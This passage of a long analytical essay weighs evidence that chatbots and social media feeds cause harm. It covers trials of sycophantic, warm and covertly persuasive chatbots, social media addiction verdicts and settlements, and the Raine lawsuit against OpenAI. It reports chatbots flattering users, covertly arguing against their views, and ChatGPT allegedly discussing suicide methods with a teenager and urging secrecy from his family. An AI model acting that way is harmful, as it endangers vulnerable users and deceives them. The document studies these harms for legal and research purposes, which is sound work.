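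Suppose instead that the model endorses the suspicion 20 times in 1,000 with the note and 18 times without it. The note has made little difference, and the company can fairly call the reply a rare failure, but it may still be at fault. If Colin brought up his neighbours in 41 exchanges and the model had a 2% chance of endorsing his fears in each, the chance of at least one endorsement was about 56%. A failure that is rare in any one reply can be likely over a month, and a company with millions of users can expect it every day.

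These cases can't be distinguished from the log alone. *DelusionEval* doesn't resolve this, because it tries each message only once. That is enough to compare models over hundreds of conversations but shows almost nothing about a particular message. Scoring by GPT-5.1 adds more uncertainty, since in earlier checks it agreed with the majority of human raters about 80% of the time. That rate is tolerable for an average but makes a score poor evidence about one reply.

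In chatbot cases, unlike many other injury cases, an investigator can repeat the event that supposedly did the damage. This could help a plaintiff who has to prove that a safer design was available. But the investigator needs the company's cooperation before it deletes the old model. A feed company that kept its old ranking model and the list of videos it had considered could run a similar test to see whether a different weight on replies would have kept the nine surveillance videos out of Colin's feed.

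Neither test would show what the words or the videos did to Colin.

### Trials of agreeable and affectionate chatbots

For ethical reasons, the trials recruit volunteers from the general population and measure milder outcomes than psychosis. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person either a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do or one that did not.

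On a seven-point scale, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be part of the reason. Participants rated its replies higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and did not check whether anyone apologised.

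Some of this harm falls on people outside the conversation. Suppose Colin quarrelled with his sister in April, talked it over with the chatbot, and never apologised. She has no transcript and may not know about the conversation. If she could read it, she would find a friendly chat in which the model said his feelings made sense, but she couldn't tell whether he would have apologised without the chatbot.

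The effect of one conversation might wear off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with 1,364 American adults. Three groups each had 12 conversations with GPT-4o over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to a version that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no conversations with the chatbot.

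People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one, though both groups spent just as much time with others. The difference is 0.20 SD. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who used the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers had planned this measure only as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

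An average like this could hide severe harm to a few people, as it could in the feed experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI were more susceptible, and found that they were not on the trial's main outcomes. There could still be a susceptible group that the trial didn't check for, but so far the evidence suggests a small effect on many ordinary users.

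The size of the effect outside the trial is uncertain. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do damage, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in everyday use. But the chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, and the trial lasted only three weeks, while some people talk to a chatbot for months.

A reader would find little to object to in these logs. Participants who used the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the other versions. Even someone who knew that a participant had become less satisfied with their friends could search all 12 conversations without finding a reply that caused the change.

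Another trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how much a chatbot tried to befriend its users. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

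The warm versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People still grew more attached to the warm versions, and were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their mood improved slightly more after each conversation than with the cold versions, but their emotional health was no better after four weeks.

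Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. It appeared in 23% of all participants. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. Based on the reported odds ratio, that is about 25% of people with the warm versions and 21% with the cold ones.

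If someone who used a warm version shows the pattern, the formula gives a probability of about 17% that the warmth caused it. The effect was stronger when people also talked about emotional and personal subjects, with one more case for every 11 people than with cold versions and political topics. That raises the probability to about 34%, still short of the 50% that a plaintiff needs. But if 10 million people switched from a cold chatbot to a warm one and the trial's result held for them, about 430,000 more would show signs of dependency. This harm is diffuse in the same sense as the harm people blame on feeds.

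The pattern is a statistical category, not a diagnosis. The comparison is between two chatbots, so it can't show how either group would have fared without a chatbot.

OpenAI's trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a similar gap. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less.

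That result is the most relevant to heavy users, but it doesn't come from the randomised part of the trial. Participants chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The average participant became slightly less lonely over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the time of year, caused the change.

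The evidence comparing text with voice is stronger, though it adjusts for time spent, which itself depended partly on whether people used text or voice. People who typed ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than people who spoke for the same amount of time. Yet someone who read only the transcripts would probably have judged the voice version riskier, because about 47% of the text version's messages were empathetic, compared with 29% for the neutral voice, and the text version more often reminded users of the value of human relationships.

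Like the feed experiments, these trials are far too small and short to detect rare injuries such as Colin's. They also measure similar things, such as mood, loneliness and habits, and find similarly small average effects. Part of the contrast between concentrated chatbot harm and diffuse feed harm therefore comes from comparing the logs of people hurt by chatbots with randomised trials of feeds.

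### Covert and open persuasion

A chatbot can also influence people without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

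Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments, which assigned people to openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have them.

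The two results also differ in how confidently a change of mind could be attributed to the chatbot. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people would have changed sides on the policy anyway. The total would then be 11 with covert argument and 31 with an open conversation. The chance that the chatbot caused a given person's change of mind would be 9% in the first case, the same as for an injury from the invented feed, and 68% in the second. The chance would differ even though both cases involved the same technology and left a complete transcript.

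An open conversation's effect is easier to trace because the persuasion happens within a few minutes, and the conversational format seems to make it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a fixed AI-written message, which is closer to what a feed delivers. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would be left after a month, still far more than the covert version achieved in two months.

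The small covert effect is reassuring about politics but weak evidence about cases like Colin's. Colin's chatbot agreed with him about something he raised night after night, while Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against people's existing views on a subject that may seldom have come up.

A difference of one percentage point can still matter when many people use the same chatbot. Among 100 million users, it would be a million people, enough to decide a close vote, yet each log would show little sign of it. Suppose Colin favours a higher minimum wage, and his chatbot mentions small firms that might close whenever wages come up. In his log, the chatbot would seem to be giving the other side of the argument. The log of someone who opposes the increase would look just as reasonable, with the arguments reversed. To discover that the chatbot always argues against its user, someone would have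 to compare the logs of many people with different views, or see the instructions the company had hidden from users.

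## Feed cases in court

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She had no transcript and did not blame any single post or video, as R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* points out. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026) describes the case as the first anywhere against a big technology company to examine addiction as a cause of damage.

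### A claim about scrolling and autoplay

K.G.M. was 20 at the time of the trial. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, she told the jury that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that as a child she was on social media "all day long". In 2023 she sued Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* lists depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance) among the injuries she alleged.

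Her lawyers blamed notifications, autoplay of the next video, and infinite scroll, which loads more posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling. In his opening statement, her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, compared the "like" button to a "chemical hit", KRDO reported. Her suit also alleged that filters that alter a user's face had contributed to her body dysmorphia.

Because of Section 230, the judge instructed the jury that it could not hold a company liable for letting other people's content appear on its platform, or even for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*). The jury could find liability only for negligent design or operation that was a substantial factor in causing her harm. In that court, Colin could not rely on the nine surveillance videos or on the app's recommendation of them. He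 would have to show that the endless stream had hurt him regardless of its content.

An endless scroll through blank posts would hurt nobody, so it is hard to separate the harm done by the scroll from the harm done by the posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court addressed this problem in her *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), which sent K.G.M.'s case against Meta to a jury. Meta argued that the scroll had merely led K.G.M. to content. Kuhl replied that a company does not gain immunity just because the injury would not have happened but for someone else's posts. The posts and the scroll can both be but-for causes of one injury, just as smoking and asbestos can both be but-for causes of one cancer.

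Isolating the effect of endless scrolling on K.G.M. would require comparing her life with one in which she saw similar posts on a feed with stopping points. No large experiment has compared feeds in this way. The large experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X either removed people's access to the whole platform or changed which posts they saw.

Kuhl's ruling also left Meta free to argue, as a defence, that the posts had caused K.G.M.'s injuries. So a plaintiff who convincingly ties her injury to particular posts can weaken her own claim. In a chatbot case, the worst reply in the log is usually the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

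### Evidence in place of a transcript

The case relied heavily on K.G.M.'s testimony. She said that infinite scroll had harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and that TikTok's endless scrolling had interfered with her sleep. A user can reliably testify that she stayed up late scrolling, but she is less able to say what her adolescence would have been like otherwise. In the reranking experiment on X, most people did not notice any change in their experience.

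Both sides used viewing data. K.G.M. had spent more than 16 hours on Instagram in one day, and when Lanier asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about this, he said it sounded like "problematic use". YouTube's lawyer told the jury that she had watched YouTube for an average of 29 minutes a day over the previous five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026). By the company's figures, she had spent about one minute a day on Shorts, YouTube's infinite-scroll section, since its launch in 2020.

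The Shorts figure is good evidence that YouTube's scrolling feed was not what hooked K.G.M. in her late teens. The average of 29 minutes a day is less informative. It covers five years starting when she was about 15, but her complaint went back to when she was 6. The total of about 880 hours could also mean 29 minutes every day or eight hours a day for 110 days and nothing for the rest. A log of each day's viewing would distinguish the two patterns.

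The record of K.G.M.'s therapy was the closest substitute for a transcript. Victoria Burke treated her for several months in 2019, when K.G.M. was 13, and testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood". Burke called social media a "contributing factor" but did not conclude whether it had directly caused K.G.M.'s problems, according to Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist’s testimony*. California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* describes two sessions with a later therapist. In January 2021, K.G.M. talked about school, having no friends, her family and Covid, and did not mention social media. In April, she reported panic attacks and named social media and her family as contributing factors.

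These sessions took place at least two years before K.G.M. sued, so the lawsuit cannot have influenced what she said in them. They show what was on her mind on particular dates, as Colin's chat log does for him. But they cover an hour at a time instead of every night, and contain only what she chose to mention. Neither therapist could have seen what was on her screen.

To argue general causation, K.G.M. relied on experts, chiefly Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who specialises in adolescent addiction and who testified for four days, as Luciano-Adams reports in *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* (2026). Kuhl had let the plaintiffs' experts testify although many of the studies they relied on were correlational, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025).

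Kuhl required little evidence to move from general to specific causation when she refused to dismiss the claim against Snap. She reasoned that a jury could conclude that Snapchat's features had injured K.G.M., because K.G.M. had used the app and an expert thought its features could cause injuries like hers. An epidemiologist would ask how much the features raise the risk. All 220 injured users of the invented feed could make the same two points, even though the feed might have injured only 20 of them.

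### Family, school and a cupcake

Meta and Google argued that K.G.M.'s problems came from her family history, learning disabilities and difficulties at home and school. According to California Insider's *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff’s Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*, a defence expert, Krishna, interviewed her for three hours, read more than 200 medical records going back to early childhood, and argued that her anxiety began before she used social media. Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (2026) reports testimony that K.G.M. would probably have had the same struggles without the platforms. Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026) reports that a therapist who treated her for years never concluded that Instagram or YouTube was the root cause of her problems.

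K.G.M. did not have to prove that the platforms were the root cause. Lanier held up a cupcake in his closing argument to explain the substantial-factor test. It contained very little baking soda, but the baking soda was a substantial factor in making it rise, according to PBS's *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*. The comparison fairly illustrates how a small ingredient can matter, but it assumes the point in dispute. The cupcake would not have risen without baking soda, whereas the defence said that K.G.M. would have become ill even without the platforms.

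The rival causes were also hard to separate from the platforms. K.G.M.'s fights with her mother were often about her phone and her fear of losing it. Heavy use may have led to fights that made her ill, and she may also have turned to her phone to escape an unhappy home. Neither medical records nor viewing data would show how much of each there was.

An earlier illness doesn't rule out a later injury either. Before it settled, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that it could not be liable because K.G.M. already had mental-health problems when she began using the app. Kuhl answered that the jury could still consider whether TikTok had made those problems worse. It is easier to prove that the app worsened an illness than that it made a healthy girl ill. The usual formula for the probability of causation would miss such worsening because it counts new cases and ignores their severity.

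### The verdict and the appeals

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and told Kuhl that they were struggling to agree about one of the companies. Their verdict was not unanimous, but California does not require unanimity in civil cases. They found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users, and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million in total, and YouTube's was 30%, or $1.8 million.

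The percentages divide responsibility between the two companies and add up to 100%, so they do not show how much of K.G.M.'s illness came from the platforms rather than from everything else in her life.

Both companies asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (CNA, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media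 addiction*, 2026).

In *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, Goldman (2026) doubts that the verdict will survive. Goldman calls the line between design and content illusory, because a feed consists of other people's posts and its design is a set of decisions about how to present them. Goldman also points to the trauma in K.G.M.'s life and to some evidence that social media helped her cope with it.

Goldman's first objection is strong against a claim about ranking, since a ranking is a choice among posts. It is weaker against autoplay, which starts the next video regardless of its content. The objection about trauma is serious, but the jury heard that evidence for weeks and could still reasonably find that the platforms had made things worse.

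The trial could not establish how much such heavy use raises the risk of depression, and the strength of the verdict as proof that Instagram and YouTube injured K.G.M. depends on that increase. If juries found for 100 depressed young women like her, the platforms would have caused about 62 of the cases at the British survey's relative risk of 2.65, but only about 29 if the true figure is 1.4. The testimony, therapy records and viewing data could look much the same at either level of risk.

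### Settlements before a second trial

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, one of a few that a court tries early so both sides can judge what the thousands of others are worth. Several such trials would show whether different juries respond to similar evidence in the same way, but so far there has been only one.

The next plaintiff, R.K.C., was due in court in August. According to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026), Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and R.K.C. then withdrew the remaining claims against Meta, which paid nothing. Kuhl's court combined the next two cases. S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Both settled with TikTok and YouTube. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports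 that Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. By 2 November, Snap was finalising a settlement with both, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026).

The companies did not disclose the terms, and settlements are weak evidence about causation. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because a trial would put its chief executive on the witness stand. A plaintiff may withdraw because her evidence is weak, or because she wants to keep her family history out of court. Plaintiffs had reason to worry about their privacy, because a Los Angeles judge had ruled in April that the companies could use sensitive evidence of other causes in the later cases, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

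### Posts and videos traced to one child

In two other cases, investigators or relatives could identify what the feed had shown. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died in November 2017. The inquest into her death heard that in her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them (13%) concerned suicide, self-harm or depression, an average of between 11 and 12 a day. Pinterest had also sent her emails recommending images about depression.

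In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly Russell died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". In a report to the social media companies and the government, he wrote that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way" and that the platforms' algorithms had "selected and provided" some of it without her requesting it.

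This is a public official's finding that what a feed delivered contributed to one person's death, and it relies on the content that the K.G.M. jury had to ignore. But the evidence has the same gap as Colin's log. Walker accepted that Molly was already depressed, and her depression may have drawn her to such posts and led the feed to supply more. The 16,300 posts are only the ones she reacted to, so the count doesn't show how many others she saw. Nobody compared her record with those of depressed girls who saw similar material and survived. An inquest establishes how someone died, and English law does not let a coroner decide whether a company is liable.

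In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok after her 10-year-old daughter, Nylah Anderson, died after imitating a dangerous "challenge". She alleged that TikTok's recommender feed, the For You page, had shown Nylah a video of it. A trial court dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived most of it, reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression rather than third-party content. The appeals court suggested that it might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching.

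The Los Angeles jury could not hold a company liable for recommending a post, but courts in the Third Circuit can. Colin could therefore sue over the nine surveillance videos in Philadelphia but not in Los Angeles. Other courts side with the companies. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit over a racist massacre at a church in Charleston, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protects a ranking algorithm.

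The Third Circuit allowed the suit to continue but did not decide whether the video caused Nylah's death. Causation should be much easier to prove in her case than in K.G.M.'s, though. A child of 10 is unlikely to attempt that particular act without having seen or heard of it, so the type of injury is evidence of its source, as asbestosis is evidence of exposure to asbestos. She might have learned of it from a friend or another app, but TikTok's exposure record could show whether and when the app had served her the video.

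The Supreme Court has been sceptical of blaming a general-purpose ranking for a specific act. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack by letting the group post and recommending its videos. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It described the algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content", since they matched any post with any user likely to view it. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the attacker ever used the platforms, or that the group had used them to plan the attack.

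*Taamneh* concerned whether the companies had knowingly helped a terrorist, which is a stricter test than whether careless design injured a user. It does not prevent a claim like K.G.M.'s. K.G.M. had a way around Section 230 because the features at issue work the same way regardless of a post's content. But in *Taamneh*, the same fact was a reason to find that the companies had no real connection to the attack.

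These cases are evidence, of varying strength, that it is possible to prove a feed harmed a particular person. Anderson's could be the clearest example if her mother proves the allegations, because it links one kind of video to one act. The Russell inquest linked thousands of known posts to one death, but the evidence does not rule out Russell's existing illness as a cause. The K.G.M. verdict shows that a plaintiff can persuade a jury without identifying any output, even with evidence that would not persuade most epidemiologists.

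### Governments need no injured user

A state can sue over harm to its population without proving harm to any particular person. On 24 March 2026, the day before the verdict in K.G.M.'s case, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made misleading statements about safety and had exploited children's inexperience. It ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*, this was the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law. The jury did not have to decide how many children had become ill.

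In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. He ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like blocked roads and polluted water. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* quotes his comparison of Meta to a factory whose pollution spreads, in this case to families, schools and hospitals. The comparison suits diffuse harm because a town can prove that a factory raised its cancer rate without proving which residents would otherwise have stayed well, though it still has to show that the smoke causes cancer. Meta objected that New Mexico's teenagers also use other companies' apps, and said it would appeal. In October, a New Mexico court imposed a separate $25 billion penalty on Meta over data privacy.

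Biedscheid declined to order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because he thought such an order might violate the First Amendment and Section 230. K.G.M. had won damages over two of those features. For now, a company may have to pay damages for the harm a feature causes without having to remove it.

Meta gave up more when it settled a federal case that four states, representing a larger group, were trying in Oakland, California. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the states' main claims were that Meta had hidden known risks from the public and had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta settled on 26 August, about a week into the trial. Reported totals range from $17.1 billion to more than $18 billion because they include different things.

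| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $12.1 billion | Guaranteed payments to the states in the joint settlement, over ten years |
| About $5.3 billion | Payable only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay a matching sum |
| Up to $17.1 billion | The official maximum for the joint settlement |
| Over $1 billion | A separate settlement with Texas |
| Roughly $18 billion | The joint maximum plus Texas |

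News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives the joint total, which covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. Texas Standard's *Meta’s child safety lawsuit settlements, including with Texas, amount to billions* (2026) adds the Texas money to reach roughly $18 billion. The first two rows come from News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) and add up to $17.4 billion, which does not quite match the official total. The guaranteed figure is the safest estimate of what Meta will actually pay.

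None of these figures is an estimate of how much harm Meta did. Meta had said in court filings that the states were seeking more than $1 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge nixes Meta’s attempts to quash star witness, key evidence*. It settled without admitting liability, for a sum that reflects what each side feared from a verdict.

The settlement also changes the product for everyone under 18. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They can choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm and can turn autoplay off. An independent auditor will assess whether the measures work. If they do, they could protect the 20 users whom the invented feed would have injured, and nobody would need to identify those users.

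Legislators can restrict feeds further than courts can, without having to prove that anyone was injured. A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 bars platforms from giving children under 16 certain features, including personalised feeds. Meta, TikTok and Google have sued to stop it, and on 3 December the state told a federal judge that it would not voluntarily delay the law (Atkins 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).

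## Chatbot cases in court

K.G.M. won her case against Instagram and YouTube without identifying a harmful post. Families who sue chatbot companies can quote the chatbot's messages, but as of early December 2026 no chatbot injury case appears to have reached a verdict. Feed plaintiffs started earlier, as K.G.M. sued in 2023 and the first family to sue OpenAI over a death did so in August 2025. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still fighting the company in a San Francisco court. The families' claims about a chatbot's part in a death therefore remain allegations, even where nobody disputes the wording of the messages.

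### Two readings of Adam Raine's log

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents found the conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, describes a steady decline. Adam asked ChatGPT about geometry and chemistry, then about feeling numb after his grandmother and his dog died, and later about suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him from January 2025, urged him to hide a sign of his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a farewell note. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day using ChatGPT.

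The complaint also cites 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for risk, allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

OpenAI's answer of 25 November 2025 draws on the same conversations. According to Carrier Management, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. It also says Adam told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts before he ever used it, and that he had asked people for help and been ignored. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also argues in its defence that Adam misused ChatGPT by using it without parental permission, using it for a purpose the rules forbid, and bypassing its safety measures. In a passage quoted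 in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI also blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress".

The two sets of counts are compatible. A reply that gives the number of a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions probably come from the referrals. ChatGPT also writes far more than its users do. Tuquero (2025) reports that it answered a message of about 30 words from Adam with 384 words. At that ratio, ChatGPT would mention suicide more often than Adam even if it never raised the subject first. But even if each of 100 referrals answered a different flagged message, about 277 flagged messages got no referral.

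OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". For example, the complaint quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and that ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. In the fuller version that Tuquero quotes, Adam had just written that his brother was "friends with what I show him". A reader of the complaint would not know that the idea came from Adam. That context doesn't make ChatGPT's response a good one, and the family can reply that it agreed with a lonely boy's doubt about his brother and presented itself as the better friend.

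The same log gives each side something to use on all three questions of attribution.

| Question | What the family can use | What OpenAI can use |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the output? | ChatGPT wrote the replies | Adam worked around the safeguards, so he helped to shape the replies |
| Did it cause the death? | ChatGPT discussed methods and encouraged him, up to the last night | Adam described suicidal thoughts that began years earlier, and more than 100 referrals did not stop him |
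| Was the design at fault? | ChatGPT kept validating him and kept the conversation going for months | ChatGPT referred him to help again and again, as OpenAI intended |

OpenAI's case is weakest on the first question. A user who gets around a safeguard doesn't become the author of what the model then writes, though a jury might assign him some of the fault. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, says Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

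The evidence on causation is more evenly balanced. J. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, told Tuquero that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to before his death. That puts the replies close in time to the death but doesn't show that he would have lived without them. OpenAI's evidence has a weakness too, because part of what it presents about Adam's earlier life is what he told the chatbot. He may have told it things he told nobody else, but he may also have remembered his past as darker than it was, or judged his family more harshly after months of hearing that ChatGPT understood him better. Medical records and testimony from people who knew him could help check his account.

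Earlier suicidal thoughts would not defeat the claim by themselves, since California's substantial-factor test doesn't require ChatGPT to be the only cause. Courts have also accepted that words can cause a suicide. Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) cites *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which a court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for encouraging a friend's suicide. Joseph Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed there, expects chatbot companies to argue first that heavy use was a symptom of an illness the chatbot didn't cause. He thinks experts will be able to diagnose the plaintiffs fairly easily but will find it much harder to say what made them ill.

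### From a bad reply to a defective design

The Raine complaint connects the replies to a design choice by citing the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for how its models should behave. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject "a space" in which to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". According to the complaint, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content in February 2025, and Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

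That rise is weak evidence about the effect of the February change, because it compares one boy before and after, and his distress was already growing. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had already begun discussing methods in January. The complaint also gives two dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. If May 2024 is right, Adam never used a version that had the rule, so his log has no period with the rule in force to compare.

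The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. GPT-4o may well have been too agreeable before then, but the admission doesn't establish that.

Even a rulebook with the right dates shows only what OpenAI wanted. It would take training records and internal tests to find out whether OpenAI trained the model to follow a given line, and whether that line changed any reply to Adam.

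California has two tests for a defective design, and the family invokes both. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A transcript is good evidence for this test because jurors can read a reply to a 16-year-old and decide whether they would have expected it. Under the second, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Adam's log doesn't show how other users benefit or how often ChatGPT replies this way. But under *Barker v. Lull*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, if a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

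The family proposes a safer alternative, in which ChatGPT would automatically end conversations about self-harm. They note in the complaint that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted lyrics, and that it once refused to make Adam a picture of a famous person. His log is therefore some evidence that OpenAI could build such a refusal, but much weaker evidence on whether one would have saved him.

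If OpenAI had ended every conversation in which a message scored above 90% for self-harm, it would have cut Adam off up to 23 times by the complaint's figures, or up to 181 times with a 50% threshold. But the last photograph he uploaded scored 0%, so a rule based only on the latest upload would have missed it at any threshold. A rule that also took his earlier messages into account would have worked better. Either rule would cut off some people who are grieving, writing fiction or getting some comfort from the conversation, and Adam's log isn't enough to tell how many. Nobody knows whether he would have gone to his parents or to another website after a refusal.

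The family's best evidence about the design comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the complaint, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. These statements support a claim that OpenAI should have tested long conversations sooner or warned parents about them, though the family still has to show when OpenAI knew about the problem. An expert could replay Adam's transcript on several versions of the model to test whether a different design would have given him better replies.

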